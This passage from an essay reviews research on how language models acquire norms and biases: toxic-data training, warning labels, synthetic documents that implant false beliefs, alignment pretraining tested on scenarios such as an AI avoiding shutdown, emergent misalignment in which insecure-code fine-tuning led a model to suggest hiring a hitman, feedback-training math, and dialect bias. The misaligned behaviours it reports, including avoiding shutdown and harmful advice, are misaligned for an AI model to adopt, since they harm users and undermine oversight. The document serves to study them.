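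The model trained on 4chan posts represented toxicity more distinctly than the one trained without them, even though nobody had labelled the posts as toxic. Simple classifiers applied to its internal states were about one percentage point more accurate on average, and more parts of the model detected toxicity very well. Slang from 4chan is unlikely to explain the improvement, because the classifiers were tested on ToxiGen, which consists of machine-written statements.

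This result counts against the argument that a model trained on text cannot represent a distinction nobody marked for it. It does not show that the model had learned to disapprove of anything. Without steering, the model wrote more abuse, and Li and colleagues needed human labels to find the direction to steer away from. Perspective API is also a crude measure that often scores a slur by the word, regardless of who is speaking, so some of the reduction in its scores could come from the model avoiding certain words altogether.

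### Reading without repeating

People's disapproval often comes straight after the thing they disapprove of. Someone on a forum writes "nobody wants you here", and the next person calls that a horrible thing to say to a new member. Standard training rewards a model for predicting both comments.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, changed the training so that only the reply counts. A classifier first marks the harmful sentences. In the simpler of two versions, the loss for a document is then:

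L = − Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), over the harmless words only

The harmful words are still part of the text the model uses to predict later words. It has to use an insult to predict the reply, even though training doesn't reward it for predicting the insult itself.

Researchers continued training OLMo 1B on about 4 billion tokens, of which 212 million came from toxic Reddit discussions. With standard training on these discussions, the model wrote much more toxic text than any other version. With a modified training loss, it avoided this and also got better at telling toxic comments from harmless ones. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve this ability, so the model needed to see the toxic ones.

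That is some evidence that a model can learn to recognise harm without learning to do it. But the classifier worked sentence by sentence, so it would miss harm that depends on who is speaking. The replies also may not express disapproval. If the next three people on a forum laugh at the newcomer, the model would learn to predict the laughter.

### Labels and warnings

Labels can also mark a text as harmful. Li and colleagues tested two older methods that add either a toxicity score or a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" to the training text, then later prompt the model for non-toxic writing. Compared with the untreated clean model, the labels roughly halved toxicity on ToxiGen, from 41.4 to 22.0 or 19.0. On RTP, they lowered it only slightly, from 31.2 to 28.3 or 30.1.

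Maini and colleagues inserted a warning marker at random points in harmful passages in the pretraining data. As the trained model generated text, a program repeatedly compared possible continuations and discarded the half that made the marker most likely. This reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 20 to about 8 per cent. When they introduced the marker only after pretraining, the rate was about 30 per cent. The program used the marker to choose the words, so this does not establish that the model itself treated marked text differently.

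A harder test is whether a warning stops a model from absorbing what follows it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied this with false statements. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that all treated some falsehood as true, such as that professionals bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). Afterwards the model generally used the false temperature, even when writing code for a smart oven, and defended it in arguments. Training instilled glaring falsehoods, such as a wrong law of gravity, less firmly.

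The researchers then added warnings to the training text.

| Warning | Effect on believable falsehoods | Effect on glaring falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| A line saying the document is synthetic and meant to make models believe something false | little or none | weaker belief |
| The same line, plus an account of which parts are false | little or none | weaker belief |
| A statement in a chat that its information is false | none | weaker belief |
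| An instruction in a document to pretend the claims are true | weaker belief on one test | no belief |
| An instruction in a chat to pretend the claims are true | no belief | no belief |

The failures are surprising because the model could read the warnings. When Slocum and colleagues asked it whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily identified them as false, but it still learned the false belief from training.

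This may be because the training objective rewards predicting each document's roughly 500 tokens, and a model that has absorbed the false temperature will predict many of them better, regardless of the first line. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend works because the training then changes how the model plays a role, not its ordinary answers. Alternatively, because the instruction contained the whole false account, the model could have copied the claims from it without storing them. However, the longer warning also contained a summary of the account, and it failed.

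These experiments concern facts, and a model might handle moral condemnation differently. If it handles both the same way, a page headed "The following views are prejudiced" and filled with confident claims about immigrants could teach the model those claims. Maini and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for rewritten text in which every sentence would be safe to read alone. The condemnation then runs through the whole text, and the model has to predict it along with everything else.

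### Examples of good and bad conduct

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on stories about AI systems affects how it behaves. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text filtered with a word list to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents about AI systems facing serious decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

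The researchers then described situations to each model, such as an AI having the chance to avoid being shut down, and offered it two actions. One was misaligned, meaning contrary to what developers and users intend. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Situations covered by the synthetic documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
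| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Choosing at random would give 50 per cent, so the first model had only a slight preference for the better action, and the bad examples at most eliminated that preference. The good examples had a far larger effect, which carried over to situations they did not cover. Filtering also helped, though less than the good examples did. Its benefit is an exception to O'Brien and colleagues' suspicion that filtering does little for propensities. Perhaps filtering helped here because the questions were about what an AI assistant would do, and a model that has read little about badly behaved AI has less to imitate.

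All four models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also chose it less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a behaviour makes it easier to correct later, which is also the explanation Li and colleagues give for toxicity.

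### Insecure code and a hitman

Examples of one kind of harm can also change how a model behaves on subjects the examples never mention. Jan Betley and others demonstrated this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They took safety-trained models and trained them further on examples of an assistant writing insecure code, which might, for instance, let a stranger read a website's customer records.

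The models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. In one reply that Resnik quotes, a model suggested that a user who had had enough of their husband hire a hitman. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

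Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the examples presented it as educational. In the educational condition, the models were still trained to write dangerous code, but the person asking wanted it for a legitimate reason.

Resnik takes the experiment as a warning that nobody can predict how widely a change to a model will affect its behavior. A developer who changed how a model writes code had no reason to expect it to give advice about murder.

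The experiment also suggests that the model has at least a rough general distinction between acceptable and harmful conduct, the kind of distinction Resnik says models have no basis for drawing. Harm could spread from code to marriage advice only if something in the model connected the two. Code about databases and advice about husbands share little vocabulary, but people condemn both leaving a customer exposed and arranging a killing. Resnik himself writes that the training seems to spread an implicit message of "be harmful", and a model could hardly pick up that message unless it already grouped harmful acts together in some way.

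A defender of Resnik could answer that the link still comes from which words occur together. Perhaps people who share malicious code also post cruel advice, and the training made the model imitate them. The educational examples weaken this answer but don't refute it. A model that reacted only to how the code looked should have changed after training on those examples too. The actual model's behaviour depended on whether the user had asked for the flaw or was an unsuspecting victim of it, which is much closer to what makes the act wrong.

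Part of the explanation is probably that further training of any kind weakens a chatbot's safety training, as training on maths problems did for Maini and colleagues. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect in its subtitle as narrow training that "erodes" safety alignment. But erosion cannot be the full explanation, because training on secure code would then have done the same damage.

The educational requests also resemble the one warning that always worked for Slocum and colleagues, an instruction to pretend. Both give the assistant an acceptable reason to produce the text, whereas a label saying that the text is false does not. Models may learn less about how to behave in general from examples in which the circumstances already explain the bad output. If that is right, developers who want a model to read about harm should consider why the harmful words are there, as well as whether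 a label condemns them.

Even on the favourable reading, the distinction could be too coarse for many norms. Nearly everyone condemns sabotage and murder, but far fewer people object when a party guest assumes a woman in a dress is a nurse, or when an office expects women to take the minutes. A model that learned what counts as harmful from what writers usually condemn could miss such cases. Researchers could test this by training a model on answers that always assign the minutes to women, then checking whether it becomes more harmful on other subjects. If it did not, that would suggest it does not group the practice with other wrongs. The models in the code experiment had also been post-trained, so they may have learned what counts as harmful as much from human ratings as from text.

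Removing or marking harmful text requires recognising it first. An insecure function looks like a beginner's mistake, and a filter for abuse or violence would let it through.

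## What human feedback and written principles add

Before developers can filter harmful text or train a model to avoid it, somebody has to decide what counts as harmful. Developers usually pay people to make these judgements, and the answers depend on how the developers ask the question.

### Labels of fact and labels of norm

Suppose a block of flats bans large dogs, and a developer wants a program that spots breaches in photographs. The developer could ask people "Is this dog large?" and count every yes as a breach, or ask "Does this dog break the rule against large dogs?" In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that the two questions give different results, although they ought to give the same one.

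The study used four invented codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules on dogs, and guidelines for comments in an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in school meals. Some participants reported which features they saw in a picture or comment, without seeing the rule. Others read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and picked out the features that justified their answer. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people answered each version of the question for every item.

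People reported fewer breaches when they judged breaches directly. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups' labels differed significantly for 38 per cent of the meals, and for 63 per cent of the meals that people disagreed about most.

Part of the gap could come from counting any one of the three features as a breach, which gives the first group three chances to find fault. But the second group also reported 11 of the 12 features less often, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Telling the first group what the judgement was for, such as clothes for an office or school, did not remove the gap. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could hurt someone. For example, an owner could lose their home if their dog is wrongly judged a breach,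 which is more serious than a wrong description of its size.

Classifiers trained on the factual labels wrongly flagged more items than those trained on the normative labels. Using the factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as adding errors to 20 to 40 per cent of the labels or discarding at least half of the training data. For the forum comments, switching to normative labels improved a small model's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points, while switching to a larger model improved it by only 2.1.

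These norm labels record whether something breaks a rule, such as a dog breaking the ban, but not whether the rule is fair. In an office where women always take the minutes, honest labellers could agree that a woman who refuses has broken the custom. Feedback training usually has raters judge more broadly which answer is better, so they can object to the custom itself if they notice it.

### How feedback changes the odds

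In feedback training, developers maximise the average reward (the score from the model that predicts people's ratings) minus a penalty for changing the language model:

Σ P(o) × r(o) − β × D(P ‖ P₀)

P₀(o) is the probability of an answer o before this training, P(o) is its probability afterwards, and r(o) is its reward. D is the relative entropy from Resnik's formulas, here with natural logarithms, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Resnik notes that without the penalty, a model can drift into gibberish that scores well. He sees a trade-off, because the penalty preserves the model's prejudices along with what it learned from text.

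We can work out how strong this protection is. Adding a sliver of probability to an answer o changes the total at the rate r(o) − β × (ln[P(o)/P₀(o)] + 1). At the maximum, this rate must be the same for any two answers a and b, since otherwise moving probability from one to the other would raise the total. Setting the two rates equal and rearranging gives:

P(a) / P(b) = P₀(a) / P₀(b) × exp[(r(a) − r(b)) / β]

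The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the exponential of the reward difference over the penalty weight.

Suppose a user asks who should take the minutes, Anna or Tom, and the model picks Anna four times as often as Tom. If β is 0.1, the reward for "Tom" must be 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, higher than the reward for "Anna" to make the two answers equally likely.

| Reward advantage of "Tom" | Chance that the model picks Anna |
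|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 0.05 | 71% |
| 0.14 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 3% |

An advantage of 0.14 is small. Developers usually fit the rewards so that the exponential of a reward difference equals the odds that a rater prefers one answer to the other. On that scale, 0.14 means raters prefer "Tom" in about 53 or 54 of every 100 comparisons. If they prefer it much more often, training overshoots and the model starts to favour Anna by giving Tom most of the work.

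If raters notice nothing wrong, they prefer the two answers equally often, so the reward difference is zero and training leaves the old odds unchanged. In this example they probably would notice nothing, because a rater sees two answers to one request, and there is nothing wrong with Anna taking the minutes once. The skew is visible only to someone who collects hundreds of answers or swaps the names and asks again.

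This supports part of Resnik's claim that feedback cannot remove harmful bias. The claim is much more plausible for bias that raters cannot see than for bias they can, since a finite reward difference can make a prejudiced answer as rare as anyone likes, though it cannot reduce the probability to zero. But the formula describes ideal training on a single request. In practice, changing a model's answers to one request also changes its answers to others, so correcting an obvious bias might weaken a hidden one or have unwelcome effects elsewhere, as training on insecure code did.

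Resnik also points out that ratings go out of date as norms change. Americans stigmatised glasses in the 1930s. Norms about shaking hands changed within weeks during the COVID-19 pandemic, but companies release models months apart.

### Judging people by their dialect

If this account is right, feedback training should improve what a model says about a named group and have less effect on what it infers from indirect clues. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested this with African American English, which has its own grammatical rules. The study used 2,019 tweets in the dialect, each paired with a translation into standard American English. For example, a tweet saying that dreams "be feelin too real" was paired with a version saying they "feel too real". The study also used unpaired tweets from each dialect.

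Without mentioning race, they gave 12 models sentences such as "a person who says [the tweet] tends to be" and compared the probabilities of adjectives like "intelligent" and "lazy". In a separate test, they asked about African Americans by name. They then scored the most strongly associated adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The table compares GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was.

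| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, by name | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Writers of African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The change in the first row is statistically significant, while the change in the second could easily be due to chance. The gap between overt and covert stereotypes widened from 1.37 to 2.08 points, which Hofmann and colleagues describe by writing that feedback training "exacerbates" it. However, the gap widened only because the overt stereotypes improved, and these results show no sign that the covert ones got worse. GPT-3.5 was also a newer model than GPT-3, so feedback may not account for the whole difference.

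The covert stereotypes also affected hypothetical decisions. In a trial where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. For defendants already guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7 per cent of the time with African American English and 22.8 per cent with standard English. They also associated African American English with less prestigious jobs. Appalachian English and text with random errors did not produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing doesn't fully explain the results.

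No court decides cases this way. Only two of the 12 models had been through feedback training. The paper also reports that the models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any recorded in people, but the comparison is uneven because the human studies asked people about African Americans as a group, not about the writers of particular tweets. People might judge the tweets harshly too.

Hofmann and colleagues think that developers remove overt racism because they know about it. They also say that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. Without such examples, the datasets don't supply the reward difference that the formula uses.

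### Matching words to groups

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap using a different method. On one standard test, GPT-4 correctly answered 98 per cent of the ambiguous questions about social groups by saying that it lacked enough information. The researchers then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a list of words and asked them to write one of two names or group labels next to each word.

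GPT-4, for example, put "boy" next to five of seven sciences and "girl" next to five of seven arts subjects. The bias score adds these two shares and subtracts 1, giving 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. An even split scores 0 and a completely stereotypical one scores 1. (The formula printed in the preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), divides by different totals and does not reproduce its own worked example.) On average, the models showed significant bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes.

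Bai and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions. In one task, the model wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then chose who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop. The models refused to make about 20 per cent of the decisions but never refused the harmless-looking word task.

The word task may exaggerate the problem. A person who has to write "Julia" or "Ben" next to "wedding" has only association to go on. *Could you be wrong* (2025) reports that when ChatGPT was given the task and then asked the question in the title, its reply indicated that it had read the prompt as inviting stereotypes. A model's account of its own answer is weak evidence, but that is a natural way to read the prompt. The racial bias was also strongest with the words "black" and "white", which have good and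 bad senses unrelated to people, and smaller with African names.

In *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, Jessica finds the results unsurprising. Feedback training changes a model's responses to the kinds of prompts it covers but doesn't guarantee changes elsewhere, so a determined researcher can always find prompts that reveal a bias. The size of the effect depends on which prompts the researcher picks. Some associations are also worth keeping, such as the one between women and yoga, if more women than men do yoga.

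A Dutch experiment shows how hard it is to separate prejudice from knowledge with such a test. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, used the word task on Straattaal, a way of speaking that mixes Dutch with words from Sranan, Moroccan languages and others. Both the models and the 83 human participants associated it with people from migrant backgrounds, and the association was stronger in larger and newer models. But Straattaal developed among the children of migrants and their friends, so a model's association could reflect knowledge of its origins rather than prejudice. Oldenhof and colleagues also question the word "implicit", which refers to automatic thinking in people but in research on models often means only that the researcher asked indirectly.

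The workshop task is better evidence because the choice gives one person an opportunity and denies it to another. Even so, it matters how often people ask models to make such choices.

### Tests on newer models

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, compared the effects of names and dialect. Between January and March 2026, 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answered yes-or-no questions about short texts. One experiment changed only the person's name, and the other only the dialect. The table gives the average change in the share of "yes" answers, in percentage points.

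| Question | Black name instead of white name | African American English instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Is this person hireable? | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Is this person self-disciplined? | −6.0 | −14.8 |

All 19 models favoured Black names over white ones for hiring, and all 19 favoured standard English over African American English. Törnberg argues that developers have corrected the bias in names, and gone slightly too far, because an auditor can easily spot a model giving "Lakisha" a lower score than "Emily". Dialect bias is harder to audit. We would expect this pattern from the odds formula, since a strong reward difference pushes the odds past the balance point and the odds don't change without one. Self-discipline also fits, since fewer people check for it.

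However, Törnberg did not test base models, so the role of post-training is an inference. The dialect experiment used only 15 introductions and 20 messages. The researcher wrote them to contain many features of the dialect, and Hofmann and colleagues had found that more such features produce stronger stereotypes. The largest gap, 77 points, was in judgments of whether the tone was professional. A model could give that answer because it has learned a descriptive norm, what employers call professional, without endorsing it. The gaps for hiring and for intelligence (18 points) are harder to excuse.

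The division between visible and hidden bias is imperfect. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The bias was larger when the models were given both versions together, as they might be when ranking job applicants. It also grew when the prompt named the dialect, the opposite of what the earlier work would suggest. Perhaps feedback has trained models to respond carefully to the names of racial groups but not to those of dialects.

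Kondapally and colleagues then trained a model to give each tweet in African American English the score it had given the standard version. This reduced the bias for some traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but the improvement was inconsistent when it rated them side by side. So developers can reduce a covert bias once they know about it and write training examples, which counts against Resnik's claim that mitigation cannot work. The uneven results, though, support his comparison of mitigation to squeezing a balloon.

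Models may also prefer standard English when they write. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English (2026)* reports that six models all gave standard English continuations a higher probability, even after a passage in African American English. When the models had to choose a continuation, Phi-4 chose standard English 60 per cent of the time, while Gemma 3 matched the dialect 63 per cent of the time. Someone who wants help finishing a message to a friend could get it back in a dialect they don't use with that friend.

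### Adding up the raters

Feedback also raises the question of whose ratings count, since developers choose the raters. Even a perfectly representative group would leave a problem, because training has to combine its members' preferences into one reward.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters differ in ways the data does not record, standard methods rank answers by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. With two options, it is a majority vote, which counts how many people prefer an answer but not how much the answer matters to them.

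Suppose 100 people compare two replies to a request for help with losing weight. One reply gives a daily calorie limit, and the other first asks whether the user has ever had an eating disorder. The numbers for benefit and harm are invented.

| | People | Effect of the calorie limit on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history of eating disorders | 90 | slightly more convenient (+1) | +90 |
| History of eating disorders | 10 | serious harm (−20) | −200 |

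The calorie limit wins the vote by 90 to 10, although it does more harm than good overall. Training then widens the margin. If the rewards match the raters' preferences, the formula multiplies the old odds by the odds of preference raised to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, even a 60/40 preference multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and a 90/10 preference multiplies them by more than three billion. Real training has a much smaller effect, but in the same direction, so a minority's objection can almost disappear from the output.

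Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A developer can then avoid answers that some raters score very badly, even if most like them. In the example, the developer would avoid the calorie limit. They found that this made a chatbot harder to trick into giving harmful answers.

However, the method gives any group with strong feelings a veto, including people who object to a chatbot explaining contraception. Distinguishing people who suffer harm from those who merely disapprove requires another value judgement. The method also requires many ratings of each answer. Balagopalan and colleagues collected 320,000 sets of answers to cover four simple codes.

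Personalised models would avoid some of the conflict, and Jessica mentions them as one way to take disagreement seriously. But a model that adapts to each user would have to know about the eating disorder, and it could adapt to a manager who sees nothing wrong with touching a secretary.

### Asking the people affected

Developers can also consult people who are more likely to notice a bias. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) worked with 20 South Koreans who had attended universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans look down on such universities, and employers may rate their graduates lower for the same work. Because exam results decide university admission, people outside the group often see this contempt as a fair judgement of merit, although family income and location also affect admission. A typical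 rater might therefore accept a stereotyped answer.

The participants tried to make chatbots produce prejudiced answers, an exercise called red-teaming. They used their experience of discrimination to decide what to try, and many gained a greater sense of agency. But they also reported stress and negative thoughts about their own group. Each session lasted two hours or more and paid $38.

The researchers screened out seven volunteers who showed signs of trauma. This was sensible, but it illustrates a difficulty with consultation, since the people a stereotype has hurt most may be the least able to spend an afternoon eliciting it. Those who do take part cannot speak for everyone, because members of the same group often disagree about what is offensive. Finding a biased answer also gives them no power over how the company responds.

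Consultation is most useful for finding what ordinary raters miss. Once someone points out that a model underrates graduates of regional universities, a developer can write paired examples to measure the gap, as Kondapally and colleagues did for dialect. The developer then doesn't have to ask the same people to read more insults.

### Principles and reasons

Human feedback has always involved written principles, because raters work from instructions. Resnik cites instructions from 2022 that described potentially harmful output as including "abusive, threatening, or offensive language". Those instructions affected the model only through the ratings. Another approach is to train the model directly on the principles.

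Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes one method. A model writes an answer, criticises it using a written principle, and revises it. Developers train the model on the revisions. In the feedback stage, a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles, and its choices replace human ratings of harmlessness.

Developers now publish much longer documents. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, released in January 2026, sets a few absolute limits, such as never helping to create biological weapons, but mostly explains the company's reasons and relies on the model's judgement. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out whose instructions take priority when they conflict and illustrates its rules with sample answers. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI trained models to recall the relevant parts of its safety policies and reason about them before answering.

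Reasons can supply information that examples leave out. The four encounters on the bus fitted both a rule about need and a rule about age. Adding "because standing is harder for some people" favours the rule about need, which implies that a healthy 70-year-old should offer their seat to someone on crutches. A model trained on millions of uses of "harder" can interpret the word fairly well, though a philosophical sceptic could still ask what it means.

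Some evidence suggests that such training carries over to new cases. OpenAI reported that a model trained only on ordinary requests in English also resisted harmful requests in other languages and in code. This shows that a model can still apply a policy when the wording changes, which is easier than recognising a new kind of wrong. Tice and colleagues found that training on examples of good AI behaviour also improved choices in situations the examples did not cover, but the examples showed conduct rather than stating principles.

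A more relevant clue comes from an experiment with the word task in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026). The experiment tested 15 of the stereotypes on newer models, with and without written reasoning before they answered. For OpenAI, it compared two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3.

| Model | Bias without reasoning | Bias with reasoning |
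|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

To test whether reasoning weakens all word associations, Apsel and Jones used neutral words that tend to appear near positive or negative ones, such as "cause", which often occurs near "damage". Reasoning did not reduce those associations. The GPT and Claude models therefore seem to have learned something specific about social groups that they apply when they can reason through the task. Alternatively, they may have recognised a famous psychological test and divided the names evenly. A disguised test, in which the stereotype affects a practical decision, would help to distinguish these explanations.

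Principles given only in a prompt have worked less reliably. Kondapally and colleagues found that instructions to avoid bias helped in most cases, but the results varied from one run to the next. A model can also state a principle while breaking it, as several did when they wrote the letter to the controlling boyfriend.

Dialect would provide a good test of training on reasons. Researchers could train a model on the principle that the way people speak is weak evidence of their ability, using explanations and examples only about British regional accents. They could then repeat the experiments on African American English. If the penalties for that dialect fell, training on the principle would have reduced a bias that nobody had marked in the data.

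### Whether this is still learning from text

A written principle is text, and the model depends on pretraining to understand it. A model that had never read about humiliation could not follow an instruction to avoid humiliating people. In Constitutional AI, even the criticisms and revisions are text that a model wrote. So a model can learn a value-laden norm through words alone, without a body or a place in society.

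But this is no longer distributional learning in the sense that Resnik criticises. In pretraining, a sentence's influence depends on how well it helps to predict a huge body of human writing. In post-training, a company can train the model towards a single document, however few people agree with it, so one paragraph can override a prejudice that appears on a million web pages. The argument that models must learn norms from the perspective of the powerful assumes that more frequent views have more influence. Post-training breaks that link, although it gives the influence to the company.

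Resnik's premise that training rewards only a match with human text therefore holds for base models but not for chatbots. He knew this and argued that later training cannot undo the mixture learned by the base model. The hiring experiments suggest that later training can reverse a particular decision, but the dialect experiments suggest that the associations can still affect other decisions. Neither set of experiments looked inside the models, so they cannot show whether training removed an association or only stopped it from affecting certain answers.

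Post-training also does not close Hume's gap between what people approve of and what is right, because ratings record what raters prefer and a constitution records what a company wrote. Resnik criticised Anthropic's 2023 principles as an informal exercise by a small and influential group. Publishing such documents at least lets outsiders dispute the reasons in them, which they cannot do with a rater's unexplained preference. But outsiders cannot change the documents without the company's agreement.
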